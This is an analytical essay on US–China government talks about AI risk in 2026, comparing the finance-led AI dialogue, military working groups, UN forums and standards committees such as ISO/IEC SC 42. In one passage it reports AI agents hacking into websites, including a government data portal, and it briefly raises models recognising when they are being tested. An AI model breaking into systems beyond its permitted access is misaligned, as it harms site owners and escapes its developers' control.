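# US–China dialogue on AI risk: economic, technical and defence channels

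## The venues where Washington and Beijing discuss AI risk

The United States and China, the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence, agreed in 2026 to hold official talks about its risks. American officials call these talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Chinese officials call them the China-US AI Dialogue; here, "the AI dialogue" refers to these talks. The AI dialogue is one of several venues. The two armed forces discuss accidents at sea and communication in a crisis, scholars and business people meet at conferences, engineers work on technical standards, and diplomats meet at the United Nations.

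The US–China AI dialogue began as part of trade talks. On 20 September 2026, Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met in New York for economic and trade consultations. China Daily's report on the meeting, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI only in its last line. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

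Finance ministers do not usually announce understandings about military operations. Bessent did so partly because he is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and worked with his counterpart, He Lifeng, to create the AI dialogue. This explains the arrangement but does not show that it is a good one, since engineers know more about testing AI systems and military officers know more about weapons. It is unclear whether the economic channel, meaning the trade consultations and the meetings held under them, can produce commitments on AI safety, or whether any other venue would do better.

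### Tracks, readouts and commitments

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. The AI dialogue is Track 1 and is the first such dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted in July.

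A meeting in Beijing on 12 November fits the description of Track 1.5, although the organisers did not use the term. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026), the American participants were representatives of political parties, strategists and business people, while the Chinese participants came from government departments, local governments, think tanks, universities and civil society organisations. Liu Haixing, who heads the Communist Party's International Department, spoke for the hosts. The next day Foreign Minister Wang Yi received the American participants and urged more dialogue and cooperation on science, technology and AI, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). None of the Americans could make commitments for the US government, but such a meeting gives private visitors time with a senior official and lets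 the official send a message without opening a negotiation.

Track 2 leaves fewer public traces. One is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary in 玉渊谭天 that proposes an agenda for the November round of the AI dialogue. The writer first talked to core participants in US–China Track 2 meetings, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and people close to the Chinese negotiating team. Ideas evidently move from private experts into Chinese public commentary, but it is harder to establish whether they move from there into the negotiators' papers.

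Much of the public record of these talks consists of readouts, the summaries that governments publish of their meetings. Each government chooses what to include, so readouts need to be read carefully. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that when US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Wang Yi spoke by telephone on 11 November, the State Department's account covered denuclearisation and the Chinese account left it out. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, China published a readout, but the White House had not yet released one when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Early accounts of the American position therefore relied heavily on what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

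The most important term here is "commitment", meaning a stated undertaking specific enough that someone could recognise a breach. Trade negotiators routinely produce these. In November China extended by two months its suspension of an additional 24% tariff on American goods and kept an additional 10% tariff in place, VOA reported. An importer charged the 24% in December could prove the breach with a customs bill. By contrast, when Trump returned from Shenzhen, he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). No one could identify a breach of that undertaking without knowing what it forbids.

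The September agreement on AI is the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). It provides for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a line for communicating about AI incidents. The only part that either side could plainly breach is the commitment to hold the next exchange in November. The White House promised it "by November", as quoted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The commitment to meet does not require AI developers or armed forces to change their conduct.

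### Three kinds of risk

"AI risk" covers problems that need different people in the discussions, and two terms help to separate these problems. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as using software or websites, to complete a task.

Accidents are cases in which an AI system does harm that its developer did not intend. The most prominent example in autumn 2026 came from OpenAI, which acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described the case before the Shenzhen meeting. For accidents, the useful discussion is about testing. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release,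 according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Requiring developers to use particular evaluation methods would be a much larger commitment for each government than exchanging them, because it would mean domestic rules.

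Misuse by non-state actors is a different problem, in which the system works as designed but a criminal or terrorist uses it. The usual examples are attacks on infrastructure and help with building biological weapons. The two governments have a common enemy here, as they do in drug enforcement, where joint work has led to dozens of arrests, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's September list. But in the CNBC interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models used in cyberattacks. This limits the common ground, because an American official who sees Chinese models as part of the threat will not readily treat the Chinese government as a partner against it.

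The third kind of risk is military use, where the danger comes from the two governments themselves. Each wants the other's forces to show restraint and has reason to hide what its own forces can do.

An emergency may not fit neatly into these categories. Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times, asked what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The people who understand the software fault and the people who would order a military response work in different buildings and, under the present arrangement, talk to China in different venues. The two sides have not even publicly agreed on how to define the key terms. 玉渊谭天 proposed an agenda that would first settle which situations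 count as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control, arguing that later cooperation has no basis without shared definitions.

### The venues compared

AI is relevant to all the channels that the Chinese official Wang Yi described after the September summit in Washington. He said the leaders wanted political and diplomatic channels to coordinate, the militaries to keep up a regular dialogue, and the trade, finance and law enforcement departments to strengthen their contacts, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a China Watch supplement in the Los Angeles Times.

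| Venue | Who leads | Last known meeting in 2026 | AI on the public agenda? | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic channel, including the AI dialogue | Scott Bessent; He Lifeng | 20 September, New York; next AI dialogue planned for 27 November | Yes | Joint statement; alert line |
| Standards committees | Technical experts from many countries | No bilateral round; members meet together | Where the committee's subject is AI | Voluntary technical standard |
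| Expert dialogues (US-China Political Dialogue) | US party, strategic and business figures; Liu Haixing | 12 November, Beijing | Not in the theme; Wang Yi raised it the next day | Ideas and messages, no government undertaking |
| Military working groups | The two defence departments and armed forces | 2–3 November, Washington (crisis communication); 18–20 November, Shanghai (maritime safety) | Not among the published topics | Rule of conduct; crisis line |
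| UN forums | Diplomats of the member states | No bilateral round; members meet together | Where member states put it there | Resolution or statement; a treaty if states negotiate one |

The date for the next AI dialogue comes from UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, which also named He and Bessent as the chairs of the September session. The leaders' meetings rank above the venues in all five rows, and what the two men agree often directs the work of the other venues. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and are expected to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen, Xi called on both sides to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

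The economic channel has AI on its agenda but has published no rule about it, while the military working groups have rules for other matters and no published AI agenda. In Shanghai, the two sides reviewed the past year's record under the Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters, which govern how ships and aircraft act when they meet, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They had already reviewed the same rules in Hawaii in May. The rules are a commitment that the two sides review every year, and no one has announced anything comparable for AI. The evidence for the Shanghai meeting is one-sided, as Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also relied on the Chinese navy's statement. The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum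 on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. Such a memorandum could in principle cover an incident involving AI, but the published summaries of the November working group do not mention AI.

In standards committees and UN forums, unlike the other venues, the United States and China are two members among many. A technical standard can provide the precise definitions of tests and terms that the AI dialogue lacks, but companies follow it voluntarily unless a government writes it into law. A UN resolution has the support of many states but usually contains little detail. The two governments also disagree about whether wide membership is desirable. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China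 Safety Coordination* (2026). The agenda in 玉渊谭天 included a call for more countries to have a voice. Two-way talks suit the American position better, which may be one reason the AI dialogue is bilateral.

After the May summit, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* examined the "uncertain promise" of the channels the leaders had just announced. By the end of September, the AI dialogue had met once. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the Washington summit had brought no major breakthrough, but they valued the working groups it set up because these could keep disputes from escalating. That is a reasonable argument for talking, but a weaker one for expecting rules on AI.

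### Where the positions part

People who favour different venues can accept every fact in the table and still disagree, and the disagreement comes down to four points.

One is durability in a crisis. A channel for AI emergencies is of little use if it closes when relations turn bad. It faced a mild test in November. On the 16th the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Trump and Xi still met three days later. A dispute over chips is much less serious than a collision between warships or a confrontation over Taiwan, so the episode shows only that the channel can survive ordinary friction.

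Another is carry-over, where cooperation in one field makes a commitment in another more likely or more durable. The case for the economic channel depends on some form of carry-over. The risk is that the channel instead produces issue linkage, where agreement on one subject depends on concessions on another. Beijing has already tied larger farm purchases to reciprocal tariff cuts, according to VOA. An AI agreement in the same negotiation could also be traded for concessions.

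The third point is authority to make commitments. Bessent's influence extends well beyond finance. Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November chip rule, which the Commerce Department issued. That does not mean he can bind the armed forces or a private AI laboratory. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump, too, has less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

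Commitments on AI would be harder to check than those on trade or encounters at sea. Customs records show whether a government has cut a tariff, and a ship's crew can see how close another ship came. An outside government has no comparable way to see whether a laboratory tested a model properly before release, or whether an officer decided to strike or merely approved a machine's choice.

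## The case for the economic channel led by finance officials

The economic channel has a practical advantage because the AI dialogue already takes place there. Finance officials took on the subject between the Beijing summit of May 2026 and the trade talks in New York that September. The announcements after the New York talks do not explain why the two governments chose these officials, but the order of events and Bessent's statements during those months suggest the most likely reasons.

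### From Beijing to New York

On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, CNBC broadcast an interview with Bessent about setting AI guardrails with China. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations were going to set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The immediate worry was Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. It had exposed serious weaknesses in software, and banks were hurrying to repair their networks before anyone used the model to disrupt financial markets. The danger was partly to banks, which helps to explain why a Treasury Secretary was discussing it.

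Bessent gave two reasons for talking, misuse by non-state actors and American strength. He thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading. He also wanted to build American practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". On this view, the talks are a way for the leading country to set the rules while it still leads. That is a weak basis for a long dialogue, because if China takes part only while it is behind, its interest should fade as its models improve.

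Much of what the public knew about AI at the summit came from Bessent. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology, and that the leaders discussed such issues only lightly. But China's foreign ministry later confirmed that the two countries had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Quartz (2026). Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks.

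In July Reuters, citing five anonymous sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation to talks in September. According to Quartz's summary of the report, the two sides had not yet settled the dates, participants or agenda, and China expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send. Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected a first meeting to produce little beyond some basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model.

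Chinese state media and commentators said Washington asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026). This contradicts Bessent's account of who was ahead, but each explanation allows a government to tell its own public that the other side entered the talks out of weakness.

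The first AI dialogue took place on Sunday 20 September, as part of the eighth round of the economic and trade consultations. China Daily's report names three negotiators but no AI specialist on either side. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official for economic and trade affairs with the United States, headed the Chinese delegation. Bessent headed the American one and brought Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative.

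AI was one item on a crowded agenda. Four days after the round, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry listed tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of an earlier trade arrangement made in Kuala Lumpur before mentioning the AI dialogue, according to Global Times. The main AI topic was a line for reporting incidents. Economic officials discussed such a line that Sunday, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as threats to national security.

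### Two accounts of the September agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted its main points. The Chinese list followed on the 26th. The two lists mostly match on AI but differ on the name, the date and a few smaller points.

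| Point | White House text, from Tulsa Today | Chinese list, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No agreement on a term |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
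| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel, to be established | The same |
| Where AI appears | Under a heading about the safety of Americans, after Iran and arms control | Seventh item, between drug enforcement and giant pandas |
| Where the economic talks appear | Under a separate heading on the two boards | Fifth item |

The two texts differ slightly on the date, so a meeting in October would have kept the American promise but not the Chinese one. Both treat the September session as the first in a series, since both refer to the "next" exchange, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) called the "next round".

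Neither government listed the AI dialogue among the economic results, and neither list names a ministry to run it. The link between the dialogue and the trade talks rests on the commerce ministry's statement of 24 September and on Bessent and He having led the first session. Trump and Xi could move the dialogue to other officials without contradicting anything they published. Supporters of the economic channel are therefore defending a working arrangement that a change of personnel could end.

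The disagreement over the name began when Trump started calling AI "super intelligence". He wrote after the talks that Xi seemed to like the new term, and the White House presented it as something the leaders had agreed. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied that Xi liked it. The ministry treated the term as an American preference, saying it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own list.

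The term "superintelligence" could cause practical trouble later, because researchers generally use it for a system far more capable than any human, whereas the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. An official drafting a rule on "SI incidents" would have to state whether it covers an ordinary commercial AI agent that breaks into a website. If the rule excluded such agents, it would leave out the kind of accident that happened in 2026.

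The two governments also described the purpose of the talks differently in the days around the summit. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Trump wrote on the day the talks opened that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Wang's goal would require joint action against misuse, whereas Trump's could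 be met without any action.

### The November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out his fullest case for the dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He now said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

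In May, his reasons mainly concerned criminals and terrorists, and the American lead. In November he added the risk that one government would misread the other, which is a reason to keep talking whichever country is ahead. That risk is harder for a finance-led channel to address, because a Treasury Secretary can reasonably discuss attacks on banks, but a misunderstanding between two nuclear powers would also involve their armed forces and intelligence services.

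In making the case for talks on AI, Bessent told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries and said that their interests would not always coincide. He had taken the same view of trade for a year. In November 2025, he told CNBC that the two countries would always be rivals but could still do some things together, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025).

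Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. A week after the speech, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese readout included Xi's call for coordination and human control but did not address American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least minimal safety measures. Asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the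 Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. This was still a change from September, when Trump was reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The most specific result was an understanding about military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account in the same article, from Xinhua, gives only Xi's general call for human control and does not mention military decisions. The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It therefore rests on one side's oral account, and each armed force can decide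 which of its actions count as "major".

The Shenzhen meeting added little to the dialogue itself. Public accounts mention no new agenda, membership or timetable for it. In September the two governments had agreed "to establish" the incident channel. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. If that description is accurate, the two sides had made no progress in two months, and may have been further from a working channel than the September texts implied.

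#### Did the November round take place?

The governments had promised another exchange in November, and the Taiwanese newspaper UDN gave the date as the 27th. There is no known English-language report of a separate session taking place, but the two sides may still have met their deadline. The September session received one line at the end of a report on trade talks, so a second session could easily have received as little coverage. The officials could also count their contacts around the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange, since neither text requires a formal round.

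As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the two governments kept the only promise in the September agreement that had a date. A short joint statement giving the date, place and participants would settle this and would harm neither side.

### The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment

Alongside the AI dialogue, the economic channel includes several newer bodies, which show what it can do when the two governments know what they want. The governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment at the Beijing summit in May and put them into operation in September.

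The Board of Trade deals with tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive. By September it had recommended more favourable treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction. The American exports include farm products, seafood, wood products, cosmetics and medical devices, and the Chinese exports include small appliances, toys, holiday decorations and children's car seats, according to the White House text in Tulsa Today. The board also launched a working group on barriers to agricultural trade.

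The Board of Investment has a vaguer task, which is to discuss investment opportunities and obstacles. According to the Miami Herald, Bessent said in May that he expected it to identify Chinese investments that raised no security problem and to stop others before they reached CFIUS, the Treasury-led committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States. In November he added that it would discuss market access for American companies in China and "increased predictability" for Chinese ones.

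None of these bodies has a published calendar. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, six months after the summit that created it, and China's commerce ministry said the agricultural working group would meet soon, according to The Straits Times. The ministers meet more often. Business Recorder's *Bessent says US, China could have very productive relationship* (2026) reported that in February Bessent was preparing to see He within weeks. They held a video call in July, in which He complained about recent American trade curbs, and met in New York in September. The timing of these contacts depends on summits and the expiry of trade arrangements, so the date of the next one is hard to predict.

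### What finance officials can offer

Much of the case for the economic channel rests on access. Bessent is Trump's lead official on China, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier with authority over the whole economic relationship. An idea that has to pass through several departments on each side may never reach a president. The incident channel shows how quickly officials with this access can get results. Bessent concentrated on it in the talks of 20 September, Berkowitz reported, and by the night of the 25th, five days later, the White House had announced it as an agreement between the two countries. In July, by contrast, China had expected to need a month just to choose which ministries to send.

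The speed is less impressive because the governments left out most of what could have caused delay. They announced a channel without defining an incident or saying what each side would report. An official close to Trump can get him to approve an idea quickly, but is poorly placed to press for rules he does not want, and in September he wanted none. If his remarks in Shenzhen mean that he now accepts minimal guardrails, access to him is more useful than it was.

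Finance officials also have many occasions to talk. According to Wang Yi in the China Watch supplement to the Los Angeles Times, Trump and Xi met three times and spoke by telephone five times between Trump's return to office and the end of the Washington visit. Economic officials usually prepare the trade side of such meetings, and they work to trade deadlines that have no equivalent in AI. The extended tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027, so the two sides have to deal with it again within weeks of the Miami summit. A stand-alone AI dialogue could lapse for a year without visible consequences. One attached to the trade talks has a good chance of meeting again, because importers and exporters will insist that those talks continue.

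Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to intervene in every dispute. By that standard, the Board of Trade has made a start. It has produced a list of goods, a recommendation and a subordinate working group, while the AI dialogue has produced nothing similar in public.

Scientists can offer information and military officers can offer restraint, but economic negotiators can also offer lower tariffs, larger purchases and easier investment. If Washington wanted China to report serious accidents within a day and Beijing saw little benefit in it, Bessent could offer to add goods to the $30 billion list in return. A scientific committee would have nothing comparable to offer. The two sides could also start with easier issues. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in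 Washington, told The Straits Times that agricultural trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build mutual trust.

So far this is an argument about what could happen. Neither government's September text makes economic concessions conditional on AI concessions, or the reverse. Ministers may also be reluctant to make such a trade. A tariff cut has known beneficiaries, such as soybean farmers and toy makers, who will complain if someone else gets it. An alert rule benefits nobody in particular until something goes wrong. A negotiator with a limited number of concessions will be tempted to give them to the people who are already asking, especially if the negotiator's main job is trade.

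The Treasury's work with banks is a better reason to involve finance officials, because the department is already doing it. In the May interview, Bessent said the Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks repair weaknesses that the new AI models could expose, and would do the same with "super-regional" and community banks. According to Lawder, he also described consultations between the US government and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Treasury therefore knows many of the institutions that an AI-enabled cyberattack would hit, and can learn from them what such an attack looks like.

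A sensible first step would therefore be for the two governments to agree to warn each other when someone uses an AI model to attack banks or payment systems. Both countries would suffer if a large bank stopped making payments, and the finance officials already in the talks could judge which attacks were serious. The agreement would not address biological weapons or military AI, and it would cover accidents only if they affected the financial system. It would also require the two sides to trust each other about cyberattacks, which each has long suspected the other of carrying out. But it would give the incident channel a clear use, which it now lacks.

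The account of the bank programme calls for caution because it comes from Bessent himself, who had every reason to reassure the markets and expressed confidence in a "smooth transition". Helping American banks to repair their software is good experience for a negotiator, but the programme he described is domestic and does not yet involve any cooperation with China.

### Who would examine the models?

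The obvious objection is that finance ministries do not evaluate AI models. Suppose a Chinese negotiator tells Bessent that a laboratory tested its new model for help with cyberattacks and found no danger. To judge this claim, someone has to ask how hard the testers tried, which safeguards they switched off and whether the model could have recognised that it was being tested. A tariff negotiator has no particular reason to know these questions or how to judge the answers. An exchange of "best practices" between people who cannot judge them might reassure both governments without making either safer.

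Supporters of the economic channel can reply that ministers rarely do the technical work in negotiations. They start the talks, settle disputes that specialists cannot, and get their leaders to approve the result. The Board of Trade already works roughly this way, with a separate group for agriculture. An AI dialogue under Bessent and He could have a working group of model testers from agencies and laboratories. China's request in July for technical discussions suggests that Beijing would accept such an arrangement.

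I find no weakness in this reply as a matter of design, but nobody has yet shown that the two governments are following it.

The publicly named negotiators in September were two economic officials and a trade representative, who divided their time between AI, tariffs, investment and an expiring truce. Neither side has named any specialists as present. The simplest test of whether the finance ministers can do what their supporters claim is whether the next delegation includes people who evaluate frontier models, and whether those people have their own session. A modest first product would be an agreed definition of a frontier model, which Triolo was already expecting in July.

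## The case for standards bodies, testing institutes and scientists

American and Chinese engineers have worked together on AI since 2018, in an international committee that writes technical standards. These standards set out agreed ways to do things such as describe a model or manage a risk, and companies choose whether to follow them. The case for technical bodies starts from this committee because it has specialists, a procedure and finished texts that both countries have accepted, all of which the AI dialogue lacks.

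### How the joint committee makes a standard

The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), is part of a joint programme on information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, and ISO lists an American, Wael Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. The committee first met in Beijing, however, in April 2018, according to its *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024).

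The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote, according to a presentation by Diab. China was among the 22 participating members in an early overview by the committee. Each country works out its position at home. In the United States, companies and government agencies do this together in a group under the standards organisation INCITS. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Lockheed Martin and the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence, among the participants.

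A standard usually begins as a proposal from a working group, a smaller set of experts on one subject. The committee puts the proposal to a twelve-week ballot of its members and names a project editor, who manages the text. The experts then write a committee draft and revise it until the committee reaches consensus. The text then goes out as a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, according to ISO (2023). A final draft must pass a second vote at the same threshold. If 40 countries voted, 30 would have to approve, so neither Washington nor Beijing could pass or block a text alone.

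International standards take years to develop. At its October 2024 meeting, the ISO/IEC committee on AI gave several projects 36-month timetables and postponed publication of a taxonomy of AI methods to April 2027, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). This process suits definitions and methods that will still be useful in three years, but it is too slow for responding to a single new model.

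Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in a report for the World Internet Conference, a forum based in China, named two bodies besides SC 42 that have started a large amount of AI work. One is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are states. Governments that want to take part as governments will prefer the ITU. The other is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association in which engineers and companies write standards without national delegations, so companies that want to avoid diplomats will prefer it. Both bodies have formal liaison with SC 42 and can see its documents.

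### What both countries accepted in ISO/IEC 42001

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. National bodies voted on the final draft between 6 October and 1 December 2023, and the standard came out on 18 December.

Both countries then adopted ISO/IEC 42001 at home, which is better evidence of agreement than a committee vote. The American version is an "identical national adoption", according to ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024). The Chinese version, *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024), by Sun, Huang and colleagues, is equivalent to the international text apart from minimal editorial changes. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant helped draft the Chinese version. That project started on 30 December 2022, almost a year before the international text was finished, according to its entry in NDLS's *Artificial intelligence—Management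 system* (2022), a Chinese catalogue of standards.

If a frontier developer follows the standard, its top management must adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible for it. The company must assess its AI risks, decide how to treat them, and study how its systems could affect individuals and societies. It must then choose controls, which are measures that change a risk, and justify each one it includes or leaves out. Later it must audit itself, review the results and correct failures. For example, if its AI agent broke into someone else's website because staff had skipped a required control, the company would have to find and remove the cause.

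The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) leaves the hardest decisions to the company, which sets its own AI objectives and decides how much of its work the management system covers. A laboratory could in principle apply the system to its commercial products and leave out the experimental models that worry governments most. The requirements cover how a company manages risk, but they do not include a test that a model must pass before release or a level of capability at which the developer must stop. They also do not oblige a company to warn a foreign government about an accident.

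The two countries have agreed on a good deal of procedure but on almost nothing specific to frontier models. The shared procedure is still useful, because a company that keeps records of its risk assessments can show them to an inspector. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not proof that Washington and Beijing agree on AI safety.

Two other projects come closer to the subjects of the AI dialogue. One is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, published in April 2024. At Versailles the members unanimously reappointed its Chinese editor, Xiaoqi Cao, but the same resolution covered more than two dozen editors, so the vote is little evidence of their view of the document. The other is a series called "Testing of AI", which the committee set up with no objections and one abstention, from Germany. When Bessent spoke in November 2026 of exchanging test methods,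 experts from both countries had already spent two years in a committee with a project on that subject.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard can become close to compulsory without any change to its text, most simply through purchasing. A ministry or a bank can refuse to buy AI systems from suppliers that do not conform to ISO/IEC 42001. This is practical because outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) describes it as a "certifiable" framework and records that Europe and the United Kingdom adopted it in 2026 without changing the requirements.

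Governments can also recommend a standard or write it into law. Japan's industry ministry, METI, recommended ISO/IEC 42001 within a month of its publication, telling organisations in *New International Standard for AI Management Systems Published* (2024) that using it would help them build reliable management systems. The standard's final draft included a warning to the people voting on it that national regulations might one day refer to such standards. China's own version is only a "recommended" national standard, but a regulator could later require companies to follow it without writing a new text.

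Trade law adds some pressure to take part in writing international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that sets compulsory technical rules for a product must normally base them on the relevant international standard if one exists. It may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A rule that follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that helps write the standard therefore influences the rules its exporters will later face abroad, which is a large part of why governments and companies send people to standards meetings.

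This pressure is weaker than it looks for frontier AI, because the agreement treats national security as a legitimate aim and both governments already describe advanced AI as a national security matter. The agreement also covers goods, while a customer who uses a model over the internet is arguably buying a service. Trade rules might shape the requirements for a robot or a medical device that contains AI, but they are unlikely to force either government to adopt a common safety test for its leading laboratories.

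### Who would do the testing

Standards committees write methods down, but other bodies have to apply them. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for testing AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

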